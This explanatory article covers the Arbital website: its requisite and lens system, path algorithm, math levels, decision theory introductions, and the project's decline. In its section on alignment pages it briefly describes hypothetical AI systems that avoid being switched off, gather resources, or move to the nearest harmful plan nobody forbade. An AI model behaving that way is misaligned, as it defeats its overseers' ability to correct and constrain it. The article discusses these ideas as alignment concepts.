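# Arbital's requisites and lenses as a model for explaining AI alignment at several levels

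## What was Arbital, and how did its requisites and lenses work?

Arbital was a website that tried to explain hard subjects to readers of very different backgrounds. Alexei Andreev began building it in January 2015 to Eliezer Yudkowsky's design. Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined in the spring of 2016, and the project in its original form ended in 2017. The founders most wanted to explain AI safety. Yudkowsky writes about AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what their makers intend, or what is good, even when the systems are very capable. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on alignment.

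Arbital's design relied mainly on requisites and lenses. A requisite was a page that Arbital treated as a unit of knowledge, which other pages could require or teach. A lens was an alternative version of a page, which readers opened as a tab.

### The problem with explaining things online

Yudkowsky began explaining complicated subjects at fifteen, first in long essays and later in sequences of heavily linked blog posts, and reported failing more often than succeeding. In Arbital's *Solving online explanations*, Yudkowsky partly blamed the tools. An explanation that suits a computer programmer loses a high-school student who is good at math, and one that suits the student is painfully long for a mathematician.

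Yudkowsky argued that an ordinary wiki cannot solve this by adding several versions of each article. People find things on Wikipedia by searching for the obvious name, so Wikipedia keeps the number of pages down. If it added a handful of versions of every article and changed nothing else, readers would have to hunt for the right one. Accessible explanations are therefore scattered around the web. A reader who meets an unfamiliar word in one of them has to click or search blindly, and lands on a page with unfamiliar words of its own. The only systematic remedy Yudkowsky could point to was the college course, where each textbook assumes that the student has taken the earlier courses.

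Yudkowsky imagined a reader who arrives at a page on, say, population genetics and hovers over an unfamiliar term to see a summary. If the summary doesn't help, the reader opens the least technical tab, and if that doesn't help either, presses a button that plots a route to the concept from what they already know. Software can plot the route, but people still have to write every version it leads to, and Yudkowsky warned at the time that the site was not yet complete even as a tool for explanation.

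Andreev recalled in *Arbital postmortem* that by summer 2015 the plan for Arbital had five parts, in rough order: explanations, debate, notifications, rating and karma. Debate meant a central place for each argument, so that people would not have to repeat it all over the internet. Notifications would alert readers to new replies and articles, and authors to comments and proposed edits. A rating system would sort good pages and comments from bad ones and resist people who tried to game it, while karma would rate the users themselves and determine what each could do. Requisites and lenses belong to explanations, though Yudkowsky thought they would also help with debate. If one web address can serve everyone who needs Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence), people have less reason to explain it again in every debate.

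### Requisites

Authors could use any page as a requisite. Arbital then recorded each reader's state for that page as "not known", "known" or "wanted", starting with "not known". *Arbital features* (Andreev, 2015) described a section at the foot of every page where readers could mark that they understood it. Following a path also gave readers the requisites taught by each page they went through. The "wanted" state usually came from a questionnaire. Since none of this involved a test, "known" meant only that the reader had claimed the knowledge or had gone through a page that was supposed to teach it.

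Arbital let authors connect pages to requisites in two ways. A page "requires" a requisite if the reader needs it to understand the page, and "teaches" a requisite if the reader can acquire it by reading the page. For example, a page on multiplication requires "Addition" and teaches "Multiplication". An unmet requirement served only as a warning, and readers could still continue.

Arbital told authors to add a requirement only when they were pretty sure that the reader would be lost without it. For example, a baking recipe with hardly any instructions should require "Advanced baking", because readers have to fill in the gaps themselves. If a page merely touched on a subject, the author should use a tag, a looser kind of link. *Moneyball* would get a tag for the Oakland Athletics, because people enjoy it without knowing anything about the team. A page could even require itself, which made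 sense for reference pages, whose readers have learned the subject and forgotten a detail.

Requirements also saved authors work. Someone writing advanced poker tips could list "Poker rules" as a requirement instead of explaining the rules. Lenses relied on the fact that authors could usually rewrite a page so that it needed different requirements or none.

Some requisites stood for an ability instead of a topic. Arbital's *Ability to read algebra* was for readers who could take in a sentence like this without slowing down much: flip N coins that each have a 1/N chance of landing heads, and as N grows the chance of seeing no heads tends to 1/e. That chance is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches about 0.37. Readers who marked the ability as known would automatically see pages and tabs with mathematics at that level. A single sample sentence is an unreliable test of one skill, and one commenter needed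 a while to understand this example because the coins seemed unusual.

Any page could be a requisite, but Arbital warned authors against declaring one for every idea they used, because requisites "aren't proof steps". They should describe the minimum a learner has to go through, and an idea that someone can pick up from a short summary should not be one.

### How Arbital built a path

A path was an ordered list of pages that took a reader from what they knew to what they wanted to learn. Arbital generated it as follows:

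1. Collect the requisites that the reader wants to learn.
2. Remove the ones the reader already knows.
3. For each one left, find a page that teaches it and add that page to the path.
4. Take the requirements of those pages and repeat from step 2.
5. Put the resulting tree into a single line, so that each requisite comes before the pages that require it. If pages depend on each other in a circle, break the circle arbitrarily.

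The procedure works backward from the goal, so it considers only pages that the goal requires, directly or through other pages. Here is an invented example with five pages.

| Page | Requires | Teaches |
|---|---|---|
| A. What a chance is | nothing | Probability |
| B. Averaging over outcomes | Probability | Expected value |
| C. Expected value in symbols | Probability; Ability to read algebra | Expected value |
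| D. Scoring outcomes | nothing | Utility |
| E. Choosing between gambles | Expected value; Utility | Expected utility |

Two readers want to learn "Expected utility". One is a history student who has marked nothing as known. Only page E teaches the goal, so the algorithm adds E and takes its two requirements, "Expected value" and "Utility", back to step 2. Pages B and C both teach "Expected value", and Arbital picks B because it has fewer requirements, other things being equal. Page D teaches "Utility". B requires "Probability", so the algorithm adds page A, and the search stops there. The student could get the pages in the order A, B, D, E, or A, D, B, E, or D, A, B, E. All three orders satisfy the constraints, and the algorithm treats them all as correct.

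The other reader plays poker and has marked "Probability" and "Expected value" as known. Page E is added as before. Step 2 removes "Expected value", leaving only "Utility", so the path is D, E. Page A is never added, because it was needed only for page B.

Suppose D's author decides that readers can understand scores only after seeing them used, and adds "Expected utility" (E) as a requirement. D and E then require each other. Arbital would remove one of the two links without considering which removal would do less harm, and the reader would reach one of the pages too early.

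The description of step 3 leaves out most of the judgment involved. Arbital's documentation mentions a "somewhat complex scoring function" for choosing among pages that teach the same thing, and Arbital's *Google Maps for knowledge* lists its signals as page complexity, popularity and information that authors supplied. Taken literally, the preference for fewer requirements is crude because it counts only a page's direct requirements and ignores their own prerequisites. It would favor a page with one requirement that has a long chain of prerequisites over a page with two requirements that have short ones.

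Authors sometimes found that the algorithm had chosen someone else's page instead of theirs. Arbital described this as "technically a feature", since two pages that teach the same requisite should be interchangeable. If the other page had an undeclared requirement, the author could add it to that page's list of requirements. Otherwise, the author could manually force a particular page onto the path.

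Interchangeability is a strong assumption because it treats knowledge as the same however the reader acquired it. In the invented example, readers of B and readers of C both have "Expected value" marked as known, though the first group has seen worked averages and the second a formula. If E then uses the formula, readers of B are stuck, and their record doesn't show why. Once someone notices the problem, an author could fix it by having E require algebra as well, or by splitting "Expected value" into two narrower requisites.

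Arbital's advice on writing fits poorly with the assumption that pages teaching the same requisite are interchangeable. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky found it productive to write the basic pages before the later ones, because he then knew what the reader had already seen. This is sensible, but an author who relies on an earlier page is writing for readers of that page, and a reader who learned the same requisite from a different page may miss the reference. Arbital rarely had enough overlapping pages to find out how often this would happen.

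### Lenses

Requisites determined the order in which a reader met subjects, while lenses offered different versions of the same subject. A lens was a child page with a box ticked in the editor, and it usually had its own requirements. In Andreev's example, the primary page on derivatives explains them with limits and heavy notation. A lens uses tangents and lots of pictures instead, for people who don't meet the primary page's requirements but want a quick understanding.

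The primary lens was the version of a page that readers saw first. Arbital told authors to write it for the people most likely to visit. People who look up "partially ordered set" can mostly handle notation and jargon, while a page on addition should use plainer terms. The primary lens also had to link to, explain or summarize the relevant concepts on the other lenses, so that readers wouldn't have to search through tabs. For a large concept such as the logarithm, it should give a high-level description and some motivating examples, then point readers to separate lenses for an easy introduction, a fast technical one, exercises and examples. A small concept didn't need most of this, and Arbital encouraged authors to be conversational and start explaining it at once.

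Arbital's guide for authors had a different rule, that the main page "is always the most technical". Authors who had started with an easy version were supposed to move it into a lens and write a harder main page. The two rules give the same result for partially ordered sets and for Andreev's derivatives, but not for subjects that many non-specialists look up, such as AI alignment. A curious newcomer to such a subject would land on a readable page under the other rule, but under the guide's rule would land on the hardest version and have to notice the tab for an easier one.

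Arbital encouraged authors to write a new lens, rather than edit an existing one, when the existing lenses failed some group of readers or when a group's background allowed a better explanation. For example, a page on massage techniques could be more precise for people who have studied anatomy, and readers who prefer notation could have a brief formal definition alongside a wordier explanation. Authors could also write a lens to replace a page that editing couldn't fix, and if readers preferred the new lens, it could become the primary one.

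An author was supposed to edit the existing page if the changes were general improvements that reused much of the old text, and to create a new lens if the new version was significantly better for some readers and notably worse for others. This is a good test because it depends on whether the differences between readers actually require different text.

An author who disagreed with a page's conclusion, for example about the cause of global warming, could vote against it or write a separate page, but could not present the opposing view as another lens, or version, of the same explanation. Keeping the reader's level separate from the author's opinion in this way matters in a contested field. The separation can't be perfect, since a shorter version has to leave out some qualifications, and choosing which ones is partly a matter of opinion.

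One of Arbital's examples of a reader who needs a different lens comes from AI alignment. A reader who comes across the page on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI system of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, may find it confusing. That reader should switch to a simpler lens, get the main idea, and then decide whether it is worth learning the prerequisites for the technical version.

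### Summaries and text that changed with the reader

Readers who only wanted to know what a word meant didn't have to open a tab. When they hovered over a link to another Arbital page, a small window showed that page's summary. Authors could write more than one summary for a page, and Arbital's markup guide includes a "very technical" one as an example. The window also listed the page's lenses, so readers could choose the summary that suited them.

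Summaries, which appeared when a reader hovered over a link, reduced the need for requisites. If most readers of a page knew a term and the rest could grasp it in a sentence or two, a link was enough, and no one had to read another page first. This relied on a guess that readers would hover over links, and the guide for authors adds "at least that's what we hope".

Authors could also vary the text within a page by wrapping a passage in a condition, and Arbital would show or hide the passage according to the reader's requisites. One demonstration page asked readers which of four descriptions fitted them best. Each answer switched the "wanted" state on or off for two requisites, and the page then showed a matching study plan, which ranged from a single condensed page to a list of twelve pages. An author could use the same feature to show a beautiful corollary only to readers at a higher math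 level.

Arbital advertised this with larger examples. Readers who cannot read logic would get words in place of formulas. Someone learning a second programming language would skip the explanation of what a function is and go straight to the syntax. Someone learning about AI safety research would see the technical details if they could read mathematical notation. The software allowed all of this, but only by selecting among passages that an author had written.

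A single address then worked for every reader, as intended. But two people discussing the same page might have read different sentences, which was odd for a site meant to gather each argument in one place.

### Math 0 to Math 3

Much of Arbital's tailoring depended on a rough measure of how much mathematics a reader could handle. The measure had four levels, each of them a requisite, and *Arbital math levels* (Eric B and Joe Zeng, 2016) describes what writers should expect of readers at each. Math 0 readers know little beyond basic arithmetic, so writers should prefer words and pictures to letters and avoid "any formula that could look remotely scary". Math 1 readers are good at math in the everyday sense, as someone who has finished junior high school in the United States might be, and can follow simple variables, square roots and a formula that the writer explains slowly. Math 2 readers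 have a strong grasp of at least one branch of mathematics, often because they work as programmers or engineers. Math 3 corresponds roughly to an undergraduate degree in mathematics or more.

Contributors disagreed about the bottom of the scale. In Arbital's list of mathematics pages, the question beside Math 0 was "Are you not actively bad at math, nor traumatized about math?" In comments preserved in *All of Joe Zeng's Comments + Replies*, Zeng objected to defining a level by the absence of something. The scale was supposed to measure whether people could read notation and understand some baseline concepts, not whether they dreaded mathematics. Someone traumatized by Galois theory, a branch of advanced algebra, might otherwise read at Math 2 but would fall below Math 0 under this definition. Zeng wanted Arbital to guide such readers toward help with their aversion rather than turn them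 away until they had overcome it.

Zeng largely got the change. The surviving text of Arbital's *Math 0*, which lists Zeng first among its authors, defines the level by a grasp of basic arithmetic and tells readers there is no shame in it. It asks authors to write at a seventh- or eighth-grade reading level. But the old question stayed in the list of mathematics pages. An anxious reader with good arithmetic would answer no to the question and yes to the definition, and the two answers lead to different pages.

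Zeng also suggested collecting sentences that a Math 1 or Math 2 reader should be able to read, so that people could find their own level by trying to read them. This would have been the closest thing to a test in the system.

At the top of the scale, the problem was instead that a reader may be at Math 3 in one branch of mathematics and not in another. Yudkowsky (2016) conceded this in *Math 3*, which allowed writers to give Math 3 readers formulas with minimal explanation, and noted that branches have their own notation. In the comments, Rogstad asked for an example of a suitable formula, and Jason Gross offered three: the Riemann hypothesis, the definition of an exact sequence of groups, and a formula for the determinant of a matrix. Patrick LaVictoire thought only the first was fair, because writers could count on readers knowing calculus or discrete mathematics but not abstract algebra.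 Mark Chimes later proposed separate scales, such as Calculus 0 to 3 and Abstract algebra 0 to 3, or requirements that named the exact concept, such as a group homomorphism.

Chimes's second option uses the requisite system as designed, and the four levels look like a shortcut by comparison. Authors had good reason to want a shortcut, because each finer distinction among readers can call for another version of the text, and Arbital advised them to keep the number of versions down. Arbital's model for this was the guide to Bayes' rule, which sorted readers mostly by math level.

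## How far was the design used to explain AI alignment?

Arbital published a great deal about AI alignment but rarely used the adaptive parts of its design to explain it. The site used those parts most fully on Bayes' rule. Most alignment pages were ordinary wiki articles that linked to one another. Decision theory, a related subject, had introductions for different kinds of reader, but the guide meant to direct readers to them never did.

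### The guide to Bayes' rule

A guide was an entry page that asked readers about themselves and then started them on a path. Yudkowsky wrote the guide to Bayes' rule in 2016 to show what the platform could do. According to *Arbital postmortem*, the team then revised it for a few months, adjusting features and trying to get more readers to stay. Going by two Arbital indexes, *By Likes* and *By Tag*, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote four of the twelve pages on the guide's longest path and Yudkowsky wrote the other eight.

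The guide worked like the demonstration page described earlier, with four answers that switched two requisites on or off. Its requisites were "Bayes' Rule and its different forms" and "Bayes' Rule and its implications". A copy of Arbital's *Bayes' rule* still shows its markup, so we can see what each answer did.

| What the reader asked for | Wants "different forms" | Wants "implications" | What Arbital offered |
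|---|---|---|---|
| A basic understanding | no | no | 3 pages |
| The basics at a fast pace, with algebra | yes | no | 1 page |
| The basics, plus why the rule matters | no | yes | 8 pages |
| Everything | yes | yes | 12 pages |

The three-page path explained the rule by counting patients in a diagram, then by mixing streams of water in a waterfall, and then in terms of odds. The eight-page path added five pages on what the rule implies for reasoning, such as why only extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The twelve-page path added four more, on the proportional, log-odds, vector and probability forms of the rule. Only the second answer in the table mentions mathematical skill, and the others differ mainly in how much the reader wants to read.

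Arbital's single-page *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* opens with a disease that 20% of patients have. A test comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The odds of being sick start at 1 : 4, and a sick patient is three times as likely to test positive, so a positive result moves the odds to 3 : 4, a probability of 3/7 or about 43%. The page repeats the problem with 100 patients and then with a waterfall, which covers the same material as the three-page path. It then proves the rule and extends it to any number of hypotheses. In one exercise, the reader draws a coin from a bathtub of fair and biased coins, flips heads, tails, heads, and works out that the coin is fair with probability 8/13. So readers who asked for "just the basics, quick" got more mathematics than those who took the slower basic path. This makes sense if speed depends on what a reader can already do,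 but people who were just in a hurry could easily have picked the wrong answer.

The guide told readers that they could still switch pages if they had made a bad choice, in particular with two buttons, "Say what?" and "Go faster". The names suggest that the first was for readers who were lost and the second for readers who were bored. The buttons may have been a better idea than the questionnaire, because people usually know whether they are following a page as they read it, and for the questionnaire they had to predict whether they would.

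In Arbital's Bayes' rule guide, an author typed in the list of pages for each path and the number of pages, rather than having the software generate them. Each start button named a particular path, such as "Comprehensive guide to Bayes' Rule". The software recorded the reader's answer, displayed the matching text and led the reader through the pages. The markup doesn't show whether Arbital stored the named paths as fixed lists or worked them out when someone pressed the button. Either way, the typed text couldn't adjust to what a reader knew. Someone who had already marked the odds form as known would still be told to expect twelve pages, although the path algorithm was supposed to drop pages on things the reader already knew.

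The authors also stretched requisites to do jobs other than recording knowledge. One requisite in the index, "Interest in mathematical foundations in Bayesianism", was for readers who would like extra material, and there was a tag for pages that existed only to be requisites. The last page of the Bayes paths carries a complaint about this kind of manual work. A note at the top objects that the page is marking the proof of Bayes' rule as a requisite. It should ask only for a technical understanding, the note continues, and Arbital should work out for itself that this calls for a proof. Below it, a reader describes not knowing whether to answer the feedback questions and follow the link to the next path, or to press "YES, I GOT THIS" first. (Pressing the button first was right.)

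### What the authors wrote about alignment

From about 2015 to 2017, Yudkowsky, Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others wrote about alignment on Arbital. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) puts Yudkowsky's total output there at roughly a quarter of a million words, which includes writing on mathematics but is mostly about alignment. The index lists Soares as the author of the page on corrigibility, and Christiano had a section for posts from a blog on AI control.

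Most of the pages name a problem or a proposed solution and then discuss it. One group, which includes the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, explains why a capable AI system could be dangerous without anyone intending it. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. Another group covers instructions that go wrong. For example, "nearest unblocked strategy" is Yudkowsky's name for what happens when people forbid an AI system one harmful plan and it moves to the most similar plan they forgot to forbid.

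Other pages describe properties that might make a system safer. A corrigible system would let its makers correct it and would have no incentive to deceive them. A system with "mild optimization", asked to paint one car pink, would paint one and stop. Yudkowsky also proposed that a fully trusted system should eventually aim for coherent extrapolated volition, which is what humans would want if they knew what the AI knew, could think as fast as it could, and understood themselves.

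*Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* (2025) notes that Arbital's alignment pages came with no reading order. Newcomers to alignment had to find their way by following links, without set routes like the four Arbital offered for Bayes' rule.

Many pages had a plain one-line description. The index introduces edge instantiation with an AI that is asked to make people happy and fills the universe with the smallest objects that can be happy. A longer description of the same page calls it a "patch-resistant problem for safe value loading". Almost anyone can understand the first description, but readers who liked it had little to help them reach the second, which is written for people who already work on the subject.

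A few alignment pages had companion versions, or lenses. Yudkowsky wrote a technical tutorial to go with the page on ontology identification, the problem of tying an AI system's goals to its picture of the world when nobody knows what that picture will look like. The page on mindcrime, the worry that an AI system might contain conscious beings who suffer, had a separate introduction. In January 2016, Yudkowsky replied to a skeptical reader by linking to a lens of the ontology identification page instead of repeating its argument, which is how Arbital hoped people would use lenses in debate.

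Arbital used the design much more for mathematics than for AI alignment. The index has four pages on uncountability, the fact that some infinities are larger than others: a main page, an intuitive introduction, an introduction for Math 1 readers and a formal version for Math 3. Jason Gross wrote three of them and Patrick Stevens wrote the fourth. The same indexes have no comparable set of pages for corrigibility or mild optimization.

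Sometimes two neighboring alignment pages were written at different levels. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* uses symbols for policies and the goals they serve. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* starts with an organization that wrongly believes it has built a sensible AI system. The system's goal is to overwrite as much matter as possible with copies of a setting in its own memory. A reader stuck on the first page might find the second easier, but would have to discover that for themselves.

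The copies of Arbital are a poor basis for counting how many alignment pages had lenses. After the original site had become very slow, the LessWrong user emmab released a copy of its public pages in *Arbital scrape*, and GreaterWrong hosts a readable version. As a commenter on the 2025 import pointed out, that version has no control for choosing between lenses, so a page without tabs there may have had them on Arbital.

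### Decision theory for economists, programmers and philosophers

Arbital came closest to its plan for alignment theory in its pages on logical decision theory. A decision theory is an account of what makes a choice rational. Under the standard one, causal decision theory, people should consider the physical consequences of their own act. Under logical decision theory, they should choose as though they were settling the output of their decision procedure wherever it is running. The difference matters when other agents reason in a similar way or can predict the choice, as computer programs that read each other's code might. Arbital presented the theory as relevant to designing advanced machine intelligence, and also to economics and philosophy.

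Arbital's *Logical decision theories* had separate introductions, in tabs, for economists, computer scientists, analytic philosophers and "everyone else". An economist and a programmer who are equally good at mathematics would get the same rating on the scale from Math 0 to Math 3, but they differ in which examples they find natural and which existing theory they have to be argued out of.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* opens with three standard positions in economics and then disputes them. The first is that voting is rarely worth the time, since one vote almost never decides an election. The introduction argues that a voter could count the votes of everyone who decides for the same reasons. If 50,000 such people vote and the election is decided by 30,000 votes out of a million, they can regard themselves as having decided the result together.

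The second is the Ultimatum Game, in which a Proposer suggests how to split $10 and a Responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In the standard analysis, the Proposer should offer $1 and a rational Responder should accept it. The introduction gives an example in which Responders accept $4 with probability 83% and $3 with probability 71%. Offering $4 then earns the Proposer an average of 0.83 × $6 = $4.98, and offering $3 earns 0.71 × $7 = $4.97. The Proposer gains nothing by offering less, so the Responder has a reason to sometimes turn down free money. The third position is that a rational person pays a blackmailer when paying costs less than exposure. The reply is similar and uses agents whose published code shows that they never pay.

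The guide's introduction for philosophers started instead with "Newcomblike problems" and discussed why the new theory beats a dozen rivals. In the original problem, a reliable predictor leaves a clear box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box, which holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected the person to take the opaque box alone. People who take only the opaque box usually get the $1,000,000, but the contents are already fixed when they choose. Philosophers have argued about this problem for decades, so it is a natural starting point for them. Economists reach it only after the elections, the bargaining and two accounts of expected utility, and their introduction describes it as "rather artificial" but worth recounting for its history. Computer scientists were to start with programs, including two that know each other's code and can cooperate where selfish agents usually would not.

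The reordering is a real adaptation, and a more interesting one than removing formulas. It required an author who knew what people in each field believe, since no path algorithm could have determined that economists should read about elections before boxes.

Arbital's *Guide to Logical Decision Theory* was supposed to send readers to the right introduction. It asked about their background, with five possible answers, and how much mathematics they could handle, with three. It also asked economists and computer scientists about game theory, with three possible answers, and philosophers about earlier debates, with four. There were 36 possible sets of answers, and each adjusted the requisites that Arbital stored for the reader.

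The questions didn't lead to a reading path. When LessWrong imported the page, it added a note that the guide was a work in progress that "didn't lead anywhere", and that Arbital had used guides only a very small number of times. The questions were also unfinished. The answer for philosophers marks the philosophers' introduction as wanted and then as not wanted. Its list of introductions to switch off is the same as the economists' list, probably because someone copied the line and forgot to change it. The fifth answer was for philanthropic grantmakers, but the main page lists no introduction for them.

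The adaptation to readers' mathematical level was also unfinished. The economists' introduction has some conditional text, with sentences about the Prisoner's Dilemma that appear only for readers who have marked it as known. Soon afterwards it gives the textbook formula for expected utility, E[U | a] = Σ U(o) · P(o | a), which adds up the value of each outcome o, weighted by its probability given the action a. The page still has a reminder above the formula to restrict the passage to Math 2 readers and write a Math 1 version, so an economist who had asked for as little mathematics as possible would still have seen the formula. The page also has a similar reminder before the section on causal models, and notes where diagrams should go.

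### Why the team turned to mathematics

Alignment was no longer Arbital's main subject by the time the team was polishing paths and requisites. According to Andreev, the founders worried about how a site devoted to AI safety would look, especially one written mostly by Yudkowsky. They expected that few people would use it for anything else and that its content would not gain wide acceptance. So around April 2016 they made intuitive explanations of mathematics the primary topic, reasoning that if Arbital became a respected general reference, its alignment pages would be respected too.

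Mathematics also suited the software, though Andreev did not give this as a reason. Authors mostly agree on what a logarithm is and what a student needs to know before learning about it. In alignment, people disagreed about which concepts were sound, so listing the requisites for a disputed concept partly meant taking a side.

Andreev remembered the requisite system as one of the biggest features built in this period, and the team spent much of its effort getting a set of about 30 pages to work together in just the right way. The site's strongest alignment writer was also writing the guide to Bayes' rule and directing the features. Readers of the alignment pages could expect to benefit only after the mathematics had established the platform's reputation.

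Andreev later thought there was less reason to start with a subject other than AI safety, because AI safety and MIRI's research had become more widely accepted. If he returned to the project, he would go back to a site where Yudkowsky and others could explain AI safety.

### One text for every reader of the orthogonality thesis

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* is a fair test of the site's promise to fit AI safety material to the reader, because Arbital itself gave it as the example of a page that might need a simpler lens.

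The page starts with a thought experiment that a newcomer can follow. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of them. An AI system that wanted paperclips could do the same reasoning without being paid. But the symbol π, for a policy, appears within the first few paragraphs. Further down, the discussion of David Hume's distinction between facts and values introduces one ordering for what is better and another for which orderings are more justified. Three later sections contain only notes about what to write, and one heading has nothing under it.

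Every reader of the orthogonality page probably saw the same text. The GreaterWrong copy shows conditional passages as raw markup on the decision theory pages, but the orthogonality page has no conditional passages that depend on what the reader knows. The page probably had no simpler lens either. Lenses were child pages, and the copy lists the decision theory introductions among the children of their main page. The orthogonality page's three children cover paperclip maximizers, the variety of possible minds, and a reply to one objection, and none is an easier account of the thesis.

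Having one text also caused trouble with expert readers. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, complained that the arguments were "crude intuition pumps". One argument on the page is that the space of possible minds is so large that some mind in it must have almost any given goal. Geraschenko pointed out that, by the same reasoning, some powerful mind should have circular preferences, which defenders of the thesis deny. Yudkowsky agreed that the early arguments prove too much if applied sloppily. He kept them because they dislodge the common first reaction of wondering what this strange new species "AI" will want, and he put the stronger arguments later. A skeptic had therefore tested as proofs arguments that were meant for newcomers. Putting them in an introductory lens would have caused less confusion.

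Christiano needed more precision than the page gave. In the comments, he asked whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be a dumb search with unlimited computing power or also had to be efficient. If it had to be efficient, he thought the 99% confidence in the thesis that Yudkowsky had registered on the page was clearly too high. They then tried to settle how efficient a paperclip maximizer had to be. Yudkowsky had assumed that 95% of the efficiency of any other agent was enough, while Christiano had assumed that the gap had to vanish as agents became more sophisticated.

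## Did the design work, and why did Arbital close?

Arbital closed mainly because too few people would write for it. The team never tested whether its design helped readers. Most of this account comes from Andreev's *Arbital postmortem*, published on January 30, 2018. He warned that most of the events were at least a year old, that the dates were fuzzy and that a few things might be out of order. Rogstad, Zolayvar and Yudkowsky reviewed the text, but the judgments are Andreev's own.

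### From a private beta to a shutdown

Andreev turned the project down when Yudkowsky first proposed it in the summer of 2014. He had looked into earlier attempts to map knowledge and found that basically all of them were dead. Half a year later, without a better startup idea, he changed his mind, reasoning that at worst he would build a tool useful only to Yudkowsky. For the first year he did roughly that. At the end of 2015 he launched a private beta for MIRI and expected other people to start using the site, but it took many more months before anyone there besides Yudkowsky slowly began using it.

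In August 2016, a few months after Rogstad and Zolayvar joined and the team switched to mathematics, the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. At the peak of this period, about a dozen regulars wrote a few pages each week. As far as Andreev could remember, the site had 50 to 200 readers a day, and most arrived through a redirect from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem. The figure therefore reflects the old guide's popularity more than demand for Arbital.

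By August the team could also see that things weren't going well. The three stopped taking direction from Yudkowsky and, after about a month of deliberation, gave up on explanations in favor of discussion. They rebuilt the site around claims, which were pages that each stated a single proposition. Readers voted on a claim by giving a probability or a degree of agreement, and bloggers could reuse it in any number of posts, so that everyone could see where people agreed. But nobody had replaced Yudkowsky in charge of the product, and the three debated even its smallest details.

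Andreev burned out at the beginning of 2017 and took a month off. He came back convinced that people wanted better online debate but would not work for it. He wanted to build a blogging platform, because people already blogged, while Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to keep to the existing plan. The two of them left, and Andreev started on Arbital 2.0 alone. He described it as Tumblr for mathematicians, who had hardly any good blogging software that could display formulas. He emailed more than 100 math bloggers and got a good number of enthusiastic replies. From about the summer, though, he found it very hard to work on the code, and by the end of the year he had given up. When he wrote the postmortem, he was closing the company and handing its software over to MIRI.

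Yudkowsky had meanwhile kept writing about alignment on the old site. Andreev wrote in a 2017 status post, *What's up with Arbital?*, that Yudkowsky was using basically all the features he had asked for. A year later, in the postmortem, Andreev complained about time spent on features that nobody used, not even Yudkowsky. The two statements are hard to reconcile, which is a reason to treat both as impressions.

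### Many people wanted to read, and few would write

People liked the team's idea for a site of intuitive math explanations, but Andreev eventually realized that they all wanted to read the explanations and almost nobody would spend the time writing them. The team hosted a writing party and approached forums and individuals. Soares wrote a guide to logarithms, and the team hoped that a steady supply of guides like it would slowly build an audience. But few people could write that well, and fewer had time to do it for free. Andreev estimated that a good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours to write.

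Commenters on the status post thought the team had never properly asked people to contribute. New readers could only propose comments, which the page's owner had to approve. One commenter had tried to open an account and failed, and another had heard that there was a waiting list. Some index pages took up to 30 seconds to load. Andreev conceded that the team had worried about trolls too early and had probably made a mistake about openness, though he couldn't say exactly when. He still doubted that opening up would have helped with debate, because the team had approached active bloggers who were excited about the platform, and even they contributed little.

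This defense is weak, given what Andreev had learned about mathematics. Wikipedia didn't pick its most productive editors in advance, and if people who are excited about a site mostly don't write for it, their failure to write is little evidence of whether others would.

Yudkowsky also seems to have kept readers away on purpose. One commenter on the postmortem wrote that he could have had ten or a hundred times as many readers by sharing Arbital's best essays on Facebook once a month, and had presumably chosen to wait until the product was finished. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never expected the versions the team built to attract lots of users, and had said so at the time. But holding back readers also gave writers less reason to contribute the good pages that readers wanted.

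Another commenter suggested paying for a first wave of explanations and letting volunteers build on it. Andreev replied that the team had considered paying people, but it wouldn't scale. That is true for an encyclopedia, but the team could have afforded a trial. At an assumed $50 an hour, an explanation that took ten hours to write would have cost $500, so a tenth of the money raised in August would have paid for 60 of them, about twice as many pages as the team had for testing its requisite system.

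### Pages that had to fit other people's pages

Andreev thought that modular explanations were very hard to write, and even harder when they also had to form a coherent sequence. The best account of why comes from Qiaochu Yuan. The team approached him in 2016 to write about mathematics, but he contributed only a few minor edits. Yuan had no trouble writing explanations elsewhere, and found answering questions on Math StackExchange "if anything too easy and addictive". There, a person's question settles the topic and shows what has confused them, and they thank whoever answers.

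Yuan saw two ways to contribute to Arbital and disliked both. One was to write a few pages of a longer sequence. Whether readers understood those pages would depend on other people's pages, which Yuan had not vetted, and Yuan would have to fit into their framing even when a better one was available. The other was to write the whole sequence, which meant keeping all the earlier pages in mind while imagining someone reading the next one. It also meant imagining many possible readers at once, without knowing where any of them was likely to get stuck. Yuan would have felt differently about being asked to explain logarithms to Alice, then to Bob, then to Charlie.

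Yuan's first objection applies to requisites, because the path algorithm could bring readers in from a page the author had not chosen. Lenses partly meet the second objection, but "a Math 1 reader" is still an abstraction and can't ask questions. According to Andreev, the dozen regulars wanted to write explanations for themselves and their friends, so they had the particular readers Yuan lacked.

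Yuan was recalling a decision from about two years earlier and admitted being worse at noticing such dissatisfactions then. Still, Andreev found the account convincing and replied that it was now even clearer how hard it is to make collaborative explanation work.

Lenses also multiplied the amount of writing. The essayist Gwern argues in *Proposal* (2024) that wikis with several versions of each page tend to fail because they have too few editors, and gives Arbital as an example. A dozen people who each write three pages a week can cover 36 subjects a week at one level, or nine at four levels. Gwern was mainly writing about wikis that let each faction keep its own version of a page, which readers may have little use for. A simpler version of a good page is more useful, but writing it is still extra work.

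In the same exchange, Oliver Habryka, who had worked at Arbital and later on LessWrong, offered a different reason why wikis decay. He thinks they thrive on subjects with an obvious structure, such as video games, which programmers have already divided into levels and enemies. He thinks they do badly on subjects that people could reasonably divide in many ways. This would make alignment a poor subject for a wiki and mathematics a fairly good one. Arbital still ran short of writers in mathematics, so an unclear structure can't be the whole explanation.

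### Incentives that came last in the plan

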